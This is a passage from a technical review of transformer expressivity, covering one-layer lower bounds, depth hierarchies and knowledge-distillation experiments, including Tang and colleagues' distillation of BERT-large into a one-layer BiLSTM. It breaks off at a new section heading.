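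At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average over all positions. The query depends only on the final question mark, so Alice can compute the part of the average that comes from her own bits. For each head, she sends Bob that partial average and its total weight, which together take m + 1 numbers, and Bob adds his own part. As in the proof for position lookup, Alice's message must hold all k bits. The message is about h·m·p bits long, so h·m·p must grow with the length of the sequence.

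The argument fails for two layers because, after the first layer, the vectors at Alice's positions contain information about Bob's symbols, so Alice cannot compute her part alone. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed that the argument cannot be repaired, because a small two-layer transformer can check whether Alice's half of the input is identical to Bob's, which Alice and Bob cannot do with a short message.

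In *Concise One-Layer Transformers Can Perform Dictionary Lookup*, Hampe, Strobl and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which the model receives a list of key–value pairs and then one of the keys, and must return the matching value. If the key and value of each pair share one position, a single layer with one head and four numbers per position is enough, with about log N bits per number for a vocabulary of N tokens. The construction places token j at the angle 2πj/N on a circle, so that each key scores highest when matched with itself. If the key and value occupy neighbouring positions, as words do in ordinary text, the model must join each pair before searching. Two small layers are still enough for this, but a single layer needs heads × width × precision of order N log N.

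### Other lower bounds, and the trouble with two layers

Composition is harder than induction because the model must apply one lookup to the result of another, as in "the birthplace of the author of this book". For example, if the list 3, 5, 1, 2, 4 sends 1 to 3, 2 to 5 and 3 to 1, then applying it twice to 1 gives 3 and then 1. Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou proved in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) that one attention layer of fixed size cannot compose functions once their domain is large enough. Sanford and colleagues describe this as an average-case bound, which means the layer fails on more than a few unusual inputs.

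*Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) gives lower bounds for one-layer transformers on three tasks: composition, finding two numbers that add up to zero, and recognising palindromes. These bounds hold even if every number in the network has unlimited precision. The number of heads can also matter separately from their width. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites a result that two narrow heads can solve tasks that one head cannot solve at any width.

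All of these bounds concern a single layer. According to *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026), even a proof that two layers cannot compute some key function seems far beyond current techniques. Transformers that look only at preceding text, as text generators do, are an exception. Chen, Peng and Wu, in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024), proved that such a transformer with k layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to apply k + 1 functions in a row, whereas with k + 1 layers the width need only grow as a power of the logarithm of the input length. The obstacle remains for models such as BERT, which read in both directions. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that lower bounds for these models would imply lower bounds for a class of constant-depth circuits, which would be a breakthrough in complexity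 theory.

The lower bounds so far are unconditional. Sanford and colleagues also report one that assumes the 1-vs-2 cycle conjecture, which is, roughly, that a parallel computer with limited memory per machine cannot quickly tell one long loop from two shorter ones. If the conjecture is true, then for a version of the induction task that repeats the lookup k times, the number of layers must grow with log k.

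### A language for every depth

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, proved that at any depth, adding a layer lets a transformer do new tasks. Their transformers round all numbers to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention. They showed that these transformers are exactly as powerful as the programming language C-RASP and an equivalent logic whose basic operation is counting.

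In the logic, #[φ] is the number of positions so far at which the condition φ holds. A formula can compare counts, and it can count positions at which a comparison holds. For example, two conditions together define balanced brackets:

- #[(] = #[)], so the totals are equal
- #[ #[(] < #[)] ] = 0, so at no point have more brackets closed than opened

The string "())(" meets the first condition because it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. It fails the second because its first three symbols include one opening bracket and two closing ones. The second condition has a count inside a count, so the formula has depth two. Yang and colleagues proved that formulas of depth k define exactly the languages that their transformers recognise with k layers.

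Simple languages separate each depth from the next. L_k contains the strings with exactly k alternating blocks of a's and b's, starting with a, so "aabbba" is in L_3. A transformer with k + 1 layers can recognise L_(k+1), but one with k layers cannot, however wide it is. The theorem is unconditional. It applies to transformers that use the same weights for strings of every length, whereas the induction bound allows a different network for each length.

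The proof draws a string as a path on a grid that goes one step right for each a and one step up for each b. Each innermost comparison of counts, such as 2·#[a] ≤ 3·#[b], divides the grid along a straight line. If the grid is large enough, it contains a rectangle that none of these lines crosses, so each comparison has the same result throughout the rectangle. Yang and colleagues fix the path before and after the rectangle, which removes one level of counting from the formula. They repeat this until one level is left. The remaining formula can compare only totals, so inside the last rectangle it cannot distinguish "up, then right" from "right, then up", although one of these paths gives two more blocks than the other.

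They also trained transformers with 1 to 10 layers on these languages. At each position, the model had to output the set of symbols that could come next. In theory, the minimum depth for L_k on this task is k − 2 layers. They trained the models on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and tested them on longer strings, up to 400. A string counted as correct only if every prediction in it was right.

| Language | Least depth in theory | Accuracy with one layer fewer | Accuracy at that depth |
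|---|---|---|---|
| L_4 | 2 | 22% | 100% |
| L_6 | 4 | 37% | 100% |
| L_8 | 6 | 75% | 95% |
| L_10 | 8 | 77% | 96% |
| L_12 | 10 | 27% | 62% |

The prediction held well up to L_11, where nine layers scored 96% and eight scored 31%. For L_12, ten layers should be enough, but training did not find good weights. The 75% and 77% scores are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a perfect model but not a fairly good one.

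Unlike BERT, these transformers cannot attend to later positions, and the trained ones had no position vectors. Yang and colleagues extended the theorem to three common kinds of position encoding, using a different family of languages. They ran no experiments with these encodings because they expected the limits to appear only on extremely long inputs. They also proved a depth hierarchy for a logic that counts in both directions, in which each extra level of counting can handle two more blocks instead of one.

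Such conclusions can depend heavily on assumptions about the model. Svete, Merrill and colleagues note that seemingly similar versions of the transformer can have very different power (*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, 2026). They studied transformers that receive extra blank symbols after the input as room for computation, and found that the power of these models depended mainly on precision and depth and hardly on width.

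### Pairs, graphs and grammars

Three papers from 2026 compare depths on other kinds of task. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, studied approximate answers. Their target function takes T vectors and returns the smallest value of 2(1 + x·y) over all pairs x and y, which is a way of finding the least similar pair. A single-layer transformer with H heads and n numbers per head needs at least on the order of ε^(−k) parameters to get within ε of the answer, where

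k = (T − 2H)/(H(n + 1) + 1) − 1

Two layers with one head each and six numbers per head need at most on the order of 1/ε parameters. With T = 100 vectors, one head and n = 6, the exponent k is 11.25. For an error of 0.1, ignoring constant factors, the bound is of the order of 10^11 parameters for one layer and 10 for two. Two layers need far fewer because the first finds each vector's least similar partner and the second picks the best of the T results. The theorem does not depend on unproven assumptions.

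Yu and colleagues also proved that a softmax head can efficiently retrieve the item with the highest attention score, but that retrieving any lower-scoring item takes a number of feed-forward parameters that grows exponentially with T.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, adapted the Alice and Bob argument to searching a graph, which is a set of points joined by arrows. The prompt lists the arrows, and the model must follow them from a starting point to a target, going back when it reaches a dead end. The model must first find where the arrow from the current point leads, which is the induction task again. They proved that a single layer that does this correctly for every graph with M arrows needs heads × width × precision of order M. A graph with N points can have about N² arrows, so one layer needs this product to be of order N² in the worst case, while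 two layers can carry out the whole search with a product of order N log N.

The proofs assume no conjecture and have been checked in the computer language Lean. But the gap exists only for graphs with many arrows. If each point has two or three arrows, the lower bound for one layer is of order N, which is below the size of the two-layer construction. Ma and Sojoudi state that they claim a gap only in how much information one layer must deliver to a single position, not in the number of parameters or in running time.

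They showed that a transformer with k layers, for k of 3 or more, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 2 steps for three layers and 129 for ten. They proved this by constructing such a transformer, so the result does not rule out that fewer layers could look as far. They also proved that a two-layer transformer learns the search procedure through gradient-based training on carefully chosen data.

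Nandakumar, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars*, come closest to the idea that depth mirrors the structure of sentences. They build a transformer that predicts the possible next words in a language where every sentence is a tree of words and phrases, and all the trees have the same height. Its lower layers identify small phrases, its higher layers combine them, and its depth grows in proportion to the height of the tree. The number of units grows in proportion to the number of possible tree shapes and with the square of the number of grammar rules.

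The construction gives an upper bound on the size a deep network needs, but no lower bound for a shallow one. Since these grammars produce only finitely many sentences, a large enough shallow network can memorise them all. Nandakumar and colleagues note that simple memorisation would take exponentially many units, but this doesn't prove that every shallow network needs that many, because another method might need fewer.

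### How much carries over to real sentences

Most of these lower bounds are too weak to rule out a wide shallow network on short texts. A 30-word sentence holds about 480 bits, while one layer of BERT-base, with 768 numbers of 32 bits per position, can deliver 24,576 bits to a position. Alice never needs to send Bob more than the whole input, so arguments with Alice and Bob cannot show that a single layer as wide as BERT's fails on a sentence of ordinary length. The InfoFlow bound is also weak here, because with BERT-base's 12 heads of 64 numbers each, k is above zero only when T exceeds 805.

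Most of the theorems are also worst-case results, whereas benchmarks such as MNLI measure average accuracy. Average-case bounds, such as the one for composition, are closer to what benchmarks measure, but they use artificial functions over large domains. In real text, a copying head can partly solve the induction task because many repeated pairs are familiar.

Nandakumar and colleagues study grammars of bounded depth because real sentences have shallow nesting, which they attribute to the limits of human working memory. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-Task Recurrence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that grammatical connections also tend to be short across languages, but that a model may still need to choose the right word from the context. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb agrees with "keys", not the nearer noun "cabinet". A single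 layer could handle this sentence by attending to the earliest noun, but that rule fails for "Next to the keys the cabinet is open." With two layers, the model can first mark the nouns that belong to a phrase starting with "to", and then look for one that does not. So even short sentences can require two steps, though this example does not show a need for twelve.

Extra width can sometimes substitute for extra depth. Chen and colleagues trained transformers on number sequences in which each term depends on the two before it, such as q_t = q_(t−1) + q_(t−2), with all arithmetic modulo 127. They hid up to eight terms in a row. Two-layer networks with a width of 1,024 had trouble when many terms were missing, but adding layers or increasing the width to 2,048 or 4,096 helped. The wider networks could store several equivalent formulas, so they did not need to reconstruct the hidden terms one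 by one. For example, if q_8 is hidden, q_9 = 2q_7 + q_6 gives the next term.

Training can also fail where the theorems don't rule out success. Hampe and colleagues found that one-layer transformers struggled to learn lookup with separate keys and values even for small vocabularies and short lists, where the lower bound is low. They also cite parity, the task of deciding whether a count is odd or even. Researchers have shown that a transformer with several layers can compute parity, but successful training has so far required a carefully designed sequence of easier tasks.

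## Distillation as a test of what a shallow model can represent

Distillation experiments can test whether a shallow network of practical size can do what BERT does, which the theorems do not settle. If a shallow student learns to reproduce a deep teacher's outputs, the trained student is an example of a shallow network that can match the teacher.

### Why success proves more than failure

As with any change in training, if distillation makes a shallow network more accurate, the network could already represent a better solution than the one it had learned. For example, if a hypothetical one-layer network has a 10% error rate after training on labels and 6% after copying a deep teacher, at least 4 percentage points of the original error were not approximation error. If the teacher's error rate is also 6%, depth was not necessary for that accuracy, at least on inputs like those in the test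 set.

Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016), in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, call a success of this kind an "existence proof". They add that a failure is harder to interpret, because the researchers may simply not have trained the shallow network well enough. A student can fall short for several reasons:

- Capacity: no setting of the student's weights reproduces the teacher.
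- Transfer set: the student copies the teacher on too few inputs, or on inputs unlike those in the test.
- Optimiser: good weights exist, but gradient descent settles somewhere else.
- Tuning: the learning rate, the starting weights or the widths of the layers are badly chosen.

A shallow student can fail to match its teacher for several reasons, and only a lack of capacity is a limit on what it can represent. Careful experiments can make the other explanations less likely, but they cannot cover every possible training procedure, so showing that no good weights exist requires a proof.

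### How a student copies a teacher

The procedure has five steps.

1. Train the deep teacher in the usual way. The teacher can also be an ensemble, which is several networks whose logits the researcher averages.
2. Choose a transfer set. It needs no labels, so it can be the original training inputs or a much larger collection of new ones. (Finding enough suitable sentences is a problem of its own for text.)
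3. Run the teacher on every input in the transfer set and record its logits.
4. Train the student to produce the same outputs.
5. Measure the student's accuracy on held-out examples with true labels, and compare it with an identical network that learned from labels alone.

For step 4, Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, used squared error on the logits. If the teacher gives logits v_k and the student gives z_k, the loss for one input is

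½ Σ_k (z_k − v_k)²

If the teacher outputs [10, 20, 30] and the student outputs [8, 21, 29], the student's loss is ½(4 + 1 + 1) = 3.

Ba and Caruana preferred logits to probabilities because softmax loses information. If a teacher gives one input the logits [10, 20, 30], the probabilities are about 0.000000002, 0.00005 and 0.99995. A student trained on those probabilities concentrates on the third class and almost ignores the other two, although the teacher rates the second class far above the first. Another input with logits [−10, 0, 10] gets exactly the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Ba and Caruana argue that the teacher has modelled the two inputs differently, and that a student learns more about the teacher by matching the logits.

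Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, kept the probabilities but softened them. They divide every logit by a temperature T before applying softmax:

q_k = exp(z_k/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. At T = 10 the logits [10, 20, 30] give probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, so the ranking of the unlikely classes becomes visible. The student uses the teacher's softened probabilities p_k as soft targets and minimises the cross-entropy −Σ_k p_k log q_k at the same temperature. After training, the student uses T = 1. If true labels are available, Hinton and colleagues recommend adding the ordinary loss on the labels with a much smaller weight. They also multiply the soft-target loss by T², because its gradients shrink in proportion to 1/T².

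At high temperatures the two methods nearly coincide. When T is large compared with the logits, and the logits for each input average zero, the gradient of the soft-target loss with respect to z_k is approximately

(z_k − v_k) / (N·T²)

where N is the number of classes. Apart from the constant 1/(N·T²), this is the gradient of the squared error. The condition about averages matters for Ba and Caruana's example. Subtracting the mean turns [10, 20, 30] into [−10, 0, 10], which removes exactly the difference that they wanted the student to learn. That difference never changes which label wins, so a student can miss it and still agree with the teacher on every input.

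Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to show how much soft targets can convey. A student network with two hidden layers of 800 units made 146 test errors after ordinary training, but 74 when it also learned to match a larger teacher network, which made 67. When they removed every 3 from the images used to train the student, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had raised the constant that its output layer adds to the score for 3. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" on images of other digits. Both networks had two hidden layers, so the experiment is evidence about soft targets, not depth.

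### Speech: a shallow network catches up

Ba and Caruana tested depth directly using TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech. For each short slice of sound, a network receives 1,845 numbers describing the slice and its neighbours, and chooses among 183 labels, each for part of a speech sound. The score is the phone error rate, the percentage of errors in the resulting sequence of sounds. The students learned from an ensemble of nine convolutional networks. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at many positions in its input.

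| Network | Learned from | Weights | Phone error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers, 2,000 units each | labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Deep convolutional network | labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks (the teacher) | labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
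| One hidden layer, 8,000 units | teacher's logits | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer, 400,000 units | teacher's logits | 180 million | 20.0% |

A shallow network with 8,000 units had an error of 23.1% when trained on labels and 21.6% when trained to copy the teacher, slightly below the error of a deep network with the same number of weights. Both methods used the same 1.1 million slices of speech, because Ba and Caruana had no unlabelled recordings of the same kind. The shallow network could therefore represent a better function than the one it learned from labels. Without a teacher, a network with 400,000 units did slightly worse than the one with 8,000.

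Ba and Caruana suggest several reasons why a teacher's outputs are easier to learn from than labels. The teacher can correct wrong labels, it smooths over regions where the pattern is too complicated to learn from the available examples, and it gives a target for all 183 outputs instead of marking one as right. The shallow networks trained on labels soon began to overfit, while those trained on the teacher's outputs did not.

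The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. The deep network with 21.9% error learned only from labels and was not the students' teacher. Ba and Caruana did not distil the ensemble into a deep student of the same size, which might also have improved. The larger student came within half a percentage point of a single convolutional network but needed about 14 times as many weights, and neither student reached the teacher's 18.5% error.

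Ba and Caruana attribute the remaining gap to the small transfer set, not to limited capacity. They trained students of 8,000 and 160,000 units on teachers of varying quality, and better teachers produced better students. The students therefore plausibly had capacity to spare, though the smaller one always did worse than the larger one with the same teacher.

### Images: equal size, unequal structure

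Two years later Urban and colleagues, including Caruana, revisited the question on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of ten kinds of object. Ba and Caruana's student for these images had reached 85.8% accuracy, but it included a convolutional layer and had 70 million weights, over 30 times as many as one of its teachers. Urban and colleagues wanted students no larger than good deep networks, and they tried to make even a negative result informative. They trained 129 deep networks, each with eight convolutional layers, using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new combination of settings based on earlier results. The best single network scored 92.8%, and an ensemble of 16, which became the teacher, scored 93.8%.

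The students learned from the ensemble's logits on 160 randomly altered versions of the training images. For each depth and size, a separate Bayesian search tuned the learning rate, the starting weights and the widths of the layers. The convolutional students also had one ordinary hidden layer after the convolutions.

| Student | 1 million weights | 31.6 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 65.8% | 70.2% |
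| Two hidden layers | 66.2% | 74.3% |
| Five hidden layers | 66.4% | 71.5% |
| One convolutional layer | 84.5% | 87.7% |
| Two convolutional layers | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| Four convolutional layers | 91.3% | 92.6% |

The best student with one hidden layer scored more than 22 points below the one with four convolutional layers, but depth accounts for less than half of that gap. The student with one convolutional layer also has a hidden layer, so it has the same depth as the student with two hidden layers. It has the same number of weights too, yet it scored 13 points higher. Without convolution, adding a second hidden layer gained 4 points, and going to five layers lost most of that gain.

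Two networks with the same number of weights may not have an equal chance of doing well, because one may reuse its weights. A convolutional filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights, and the network applies them at all 1,024 positions in the image. To do the same work, an ordinary hidden layer needs a separate unit for each position, each connected to all 3,072 input numbers, which takes 3.1 million weights. A hidden layer with 31.6 million weights could reproduce only ten filters, whereas the student with one convolutional layer had at least 200. Parameter-matched comparisons therefore measure both depth and how well an architecture's built-in structure suits the task. Shallow language models built from an LSTM or an attention layer also reuse weights, applying the same ones to every word, so the poor score of a plain hidden layer on photographs is weak evidence about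 them.

Depth still mattered among the convolutional students. One convolutional layer with 31.6 million weights scored slightly lower than two layers with 1 million. Training accounted for some of the benefit of depth. At 10 million weights, networks that learned from labels scored 84.6% with one convolutional layer and 91.8% with four. Distillation raised these scores to 87.3% and 92.6%, which narrowed the gap from about 7 points to about 5. Students also needed fewer layers than their teachers, since four convolutional layers nearly equalled the best single network with eight.

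Urban and colleagues conclude that a shallow network with no convolution and at most 100 million weights is very unlikely ever to match a convolutional network on these images. They base this judgement on a thorough search, but their remark about failures applies here too.

### Accuracy and fidelity

Ba and Caruana report error rates but not fidelity, which researchers usually measure as the share of inputs on which student and teacher choose the same label. Their speech result therefore shows that a shallow network can be as accurate as a deep one, but not that it can compute what the deep one has learned.

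Two accurate models often agree even if neither has copied the other, so high agreement alone doesn't show that a student has copied its teacher. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* gives an example with three independent models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The weakest and strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the two strongest must agree on at least 70%. A control student trained to copy a different teacher shows how much agreement to expect without copying. In the paper's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, control students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did. No student agreed with an ensemble of five networks on more than 86% of inputs. Students also matched their teachers poorly on a text task, judging the sentiment of film reviews.

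The same researchers measured the shortfall in self-distillation, where a perfect match is certainly possible. A student with 20 layers agreed with its teacher on 79% of the training images after 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. The student was trained on these same images, so a shortage of new examples did not cause the gap. They then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% or less, training led to a poor solution. At 37.5%, the student reached nearly 100% agreement.

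A student that certainly has the capacity to copy its teacher can still agree with it on only 80% of inputs, so that level of agreement is no evidence that a shallow student lacks capacity. A student with the same design as its teacher sometimes becomes more accurate than the teacher, which is possible only because it fails to copy the teacher exactly. But when the teacher was an ensemble much more accurate than the student would be on its own, students that copied it more closely were also more accurate.

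### What passes from teacher to student

Recent work casts doubt on how much of the teacher's function distillation transfers to the student. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained 4,189 models on images, audio and text, and compared distilled students with two kinds of control. One was an independent network that started from the same weights as the teacher but saw the data in a different order. The other was a student whose teacher gave every class the same probability and so provided no information. The results for one teacher on a set of spoken commands were as follows.

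| Network | Accuracy | Disagreement with the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Independent network | 87.0% | 14.4% |
| Student of the real teacher | 88.7% | 11.4% |
| Student of the uninformative teacher | 89.2% | 12.5% |

The real teacher produced the closest copy, but the uninformative one produced the most accurate student. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that distillation often works as a regulariser, discouraging overconfident answers and so limiting overfitting. When students did learn to imitate the teacher, they copied its mistakes disproportionately. In one experiment on photographs, distillation raised agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by about 12 percentage points, far more than it raised agreement with the right ones.

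In contrast, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* reports a large benefit from copying a teacher when the student has less data than its teacher had. On CIFAR-100, a student with a tenth of the teacher's training data reached 35% accuracy when trained on labels alone. Smoothing the labels, which spreads a little probability evenly over the wrong classes, added 0.4 points, while copying the teacher added 25 points. With the full dataset, smoothing added only 0.5 points and copying the teacher added 2.1. The two studies are compatible if a teacher helps most when it has seen examples that the student has not, since Mason-Williams and colleagues trained students and teachers on the same datasets.

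Distillation can even help when the teacher is worse than the student. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, pretrained language models with 1.7 billion weights under 24 teachers. A teacher less than half that size, trained on fewer tokens than the student, still raised the student's average score on 15 benchmarks by 1.3%. The teacher that raised scores most was the same size as the student and had trained for longer, while a teacher nearly five times as large with the same amount of training helped less. Students generally did better when trained on both the teacher's predictions and the actual next words than on the predictions alone.

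A shallow student that scores higher after distillation still proves that a shallow network can reach that accuracy, whatever the reason training found the better weights. But the higher score is poor evidence that the student has learned the teacher's function.

Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, put the distinction into a mathematical model with three functions: the truth t₀, the teacher t and the student s. They define two errors:

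- E_ts = ½ × the average of (t − s)², the student's error in copying the teacher
- E_t₀s = ½ × the average of (t₀ − s)², the student's error on the real task

In the model, all three functions are networks with one hidden layer, and the true function depends on a hidden factor that the teacher cannot represent. Hara and Hino proved that strengthening this factor increases the student's task error without changing its training or its copying error. They propose the gap between task error and copying error, E_t₀s − E_ts, as a diagnostic. In an invented example, a student with a copying error of 0.01 and a task error of 0.20 has copied a bad teacher well. If those errors were 0.20 and 0.21, the student would have failed to copy, which Hara and Hino treat as a sign of too little capacity. The experiment with identical networks shows that the optimiser can also cause this failure.

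### When the weights exist but copying does not find them

Sometimes a student fails to match its teacher only because it needs more data or more training time. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) describes students with one hidden layer that learned from a teacher's soft labels on 65% of the teacher's examples, and compares them with students whose soft labels had been shuffled among examples of the same class. When the teacher had seen 50,000 examples or fewer, the two kinds of student scored about the same. At 100,000 examples, they also scored about the same at first. Then the accuracy of the student with the correct soft labels jumped as it recovered the teacher's function, so a researcher who stopped training before that point would have recorded a failure.

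*Efficient Knowledge Distillation via Curriculum Extraction* (Gupta and Karmalkar, 2025) analyses a case in which the usual procedure fails even though the student is large enough. The task is sparse parity. The input is a list of d numbers, each 1 or −1, and the answer is the product of k particular numbers in the list. The student has to learn which k numbers matter, and with d = 100 and k = 6 there are about 1.2 billion possible choices.

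A network with one hidden layer of on the order of k·2^k units can compute the product of the k relevant inputs. But no single input gives any information about the product, so an accurate teacher's final output does not help the student find the relevant inputs. Building on a result from *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (2024), Gupta and Karmalkar show that a student that copies only the outputs of a sufficiently accurate teacher needs at least on the order of d^(k−1) examples, which is 10^10 for d = 100 inputs and k = 6.

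Their alternative trains the student one layer at a time. The hidden layer first learns to match random mixtures of the teacher's hidden units, which do correlate with the relevant inputs. Once the student has found those inputs, only about 2^k = 64 possible parities remain, and it identifies the right one by copying the teacher's output. The number of examples needed then grows as a fixed power of d, multiplied by a factor exponential only in k. In the experiment, the teacher had 50,000 hidden units and the student 100. The student was capable of the task, but copying only the final output brought no real improvement after 2 million training steps, while the layer-by-layer method succeeded within 1 million.

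This appears to conflict with a theorem in Boix-Adserà (2024), *Towards a theory of model distillation*, which measures a student's error as the probability that it disagrees with its teacher on a random input. If students can copy every teacher of a given kind as closely as desired, then about log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to find a student with error at most ε, with a probability δ of failing. For 1% disagreement and a 1% chance of failure, that is around 460 examples, up to a constant factor, however complicated the models are. The theorem applies to any countable set of models, including all networks with finite-precision weights.

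The two results are consistent because they assume different resources. Boix-Adserà's distiller has access to the teacher's weights and unlimited computing time, and the theorem provides no efficient algorithm. Gupta and Karmalkar's one-shot student is trained only on the teacher's outputs and learns by gradient descent, as nearly all students do in practice. So a shallow student may fail even when suitable weights exist and a few hundred examples would in principle be enough to identify them.

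Layer-by-layer teaching is harder to apply when the student is much shallower than its teacher. Gupta and Karmalkar define their method for a student and a teacher with the same number of layers, so each student layer can learn from its counterpart. The method also beat copying the final outputs on BERT-style models with Wikipedia text, but both networks had 12 layers. A student with one recurrent layer has no counterpart for most of BERT's layers, so in the simplest form of distillation it learns only from BERT's final logits.

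## Distilling BERT into a single recurrent layer

Tang and colleagues used this simplest form of distillation in 2019. Their teacher was the 24-layer BERT-large, fine-tuned separately on SST-2, QQP and MNLI. Their student was a one-layer BiLSTM with a small classifier on top, and they chose either 150 or 300 units per direction by validation score. The student started from 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News text and had no other pretraining. Tang and colleagues deliberately left out attention and similar refinements to see what a plain BiLSTM could do.

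Tang and colleagues trained the student to match BERT's logits under a squared-error loss. They left out a second loss on the true labels because the logits alone worked best in preliminary experiments. As a control, they trained a BiLSTM of the same kind on the original labels, without a teacher.

### Sentences for the teacher to label

A student needs many inputs on which to copy its teacher. Researchers who work with photographs can rotate them or add noise, but it is harder to alter a sentence and still have a sentence. Tang and colleagues did it anyway, with three rules:

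- With probability 0.1, replace a word with a blank.
- With probability 0.1, replace a word with another of the same part of speech, choosing common words more often.
- After going through all the words, with probability 0.25, keep only a run of one to five words and throw away the rest.

For "I loved the comedy", the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each word. If the draws are 0.62, 0.05, 0.81 and 0.14, it replaces "loved" with a blank because 0.05 is below 0.1, and "comedy" with another noun because 0.14 is between 0.1 and 0.2. The result might be "I ___ the director". A quarter of the time, the program then shortens this to a fragment such as "the director". It makes up to 20 versions of each SST-2 sentence, about 1.3 million in all, and up to 10 of each QQP and MNLI pair.

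These edits would spoil ordinary training data. Changing "What do pigs eat?" to "How do pigs eat?" gives a different question, so the old label may be wrong. In distillation, BERT labels the new sentence from scratch, so the old label doesn't matter. Sentences with blanks are useful too, because BERT is less confident about "I ___ the comedy" than about "I loved the comedy", and the student can learn from the difference how much "loved" contributes.

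### How much of the gap the student closed

The test scores below are accuracies. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training set (matched) and one with different kinds (mismatched). ELMo is an older pretrained language model built from LSTMs, with 93.6 million weights.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer BiLSTM, from labels | 86.7 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 68.3 |
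| One-layer BiLSTM, distilled | 90.7 | 88.1 | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| ELMo baseline from GLUE | 90.4 | 84.3 | 74.1 | 74.5 |
| BERT-base | 93.5 | 89.2 | 84.6 | 83.4 |
| BERT-large (the teacher) | 94.9 | 89.3 | 86.7 | 85.9 |

The gains are similar in size, between 1.9 and 4.3 points, but the student had much further to go on some tasks than on others. A fairer measure is the share of the original gap that distillation closed:

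share = (distilled − undistilled) / (teacher − undistilled)

Distillation closes about 49% of the single recurrent layer's gap to BERT-large on sentiment classification (SST-2, 4.0 of 8.2 points) and about 61% on duplicate-question detection (QQP, 1.9 of 3.1 points). On natural language inference (matched MNLI), it closes only about 24% (4.3 of 18.0 points).

The share of the gap closed depends heavily on the starting point. GLUE's own two-layer BiLSTM, also trained without a teacher, scored 81.7 on QQP and 70.3 on matched MNLI. Measured from those scores, the distilled student closed 84% of the gap on QQP and 16% on MNLI. The share also depends on the metric. On QQP, where the two labels are unbalanced, Tang and colleagues also report F1, which balances missed duplicates against false alarms, and by F1 the share is 54%. *RT-SEMamba* (2026), a paper on removing noise from speech, calls the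 same ratio "GapRecovery". Its one-layer student recovered 19% to 64% of the distance to an eight-layer teacher, depending on which of four measures of sound quality the ratio uses. The order of the three language tasks by share is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Are shallow BiLSTMs more expressive than people thought?

Tang and colleagues conclude that shallow BiLSTMs are "more expressive for natural language tasks than previously thought". In one sense their result proves this. Distillation cut a one-layer BiLSTM's error on the SST-2 test sentences from 13.3% to 9.3%, so at least 4 points of the original error were not approximation error, and 86.7% accuracy was not the architecture's limit.

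The experiment doesn't support the stronger claim that one recurrent layer can compute what BERT has learned. Tang and colleagues report the student's accuracy but not how often its predictions match BERT's, so the two could disagree on as many as 14.4% of the SST-2 test sentences. They emphasise the comparison with ELMo, which is a lower bar than BERT. The student leads ELMo by 0.3 points on SST-2, which is five or six of about 1,800 test sentences, and trails it on MNLI.

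The result also doesn't show what causes the remaining gap, because the student differs from BERT-large in size, pretraining and how it reads pairs of sentences, as well as in depth.

### What the size comparison leaves out

Tang and colleagues give the size of their student as 0.96 million weights, 349 times fewer than BERT-large's 335 million. The figure is for the 150-unit version, and the 300-unit version has 2.2 million. Neither figure includes the word vectors. The student reads each word as two vectors of 300 numbers, a fixed copy and a copy that training can adjust, so one direction of the LSTM needs about

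4 × 150 × (600 + 150) = 450,000 weights.

The factor of 4 accounts for the three gates and the new content. The two directions have 900,000 weights in total and the classifier has about 60,000, which makes 0.96 million before counting the word vectors. With a vocabulary of, for example, 20,000 words, the two copies of the word vectors would add 12 million numbers, and BERT-large would be about 26 times larger than the student instead of 349 times.

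On one graphics processor, the student labelled the 67,350 training sentences of SST-2 in 2.4 seconds, while BERT-large took 1,060 seconds.

The student has far fewer weights than BERT-large, whether or not the word vectors are counted. A BiLSTM of this design would need one layer of about 6,200 units in each direction to reach 335 million weights, and Tang and colleagues did not train one near that size. The mismatch makes the student's successes, such as coming within 1.2 points of BERT-large on QQP, more impressive. But it also makes the failures harder to interpret, because the student's 13.7-point deficit on MNLI might come from having one layer or from having so few weights.

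### Reading two sentences apart

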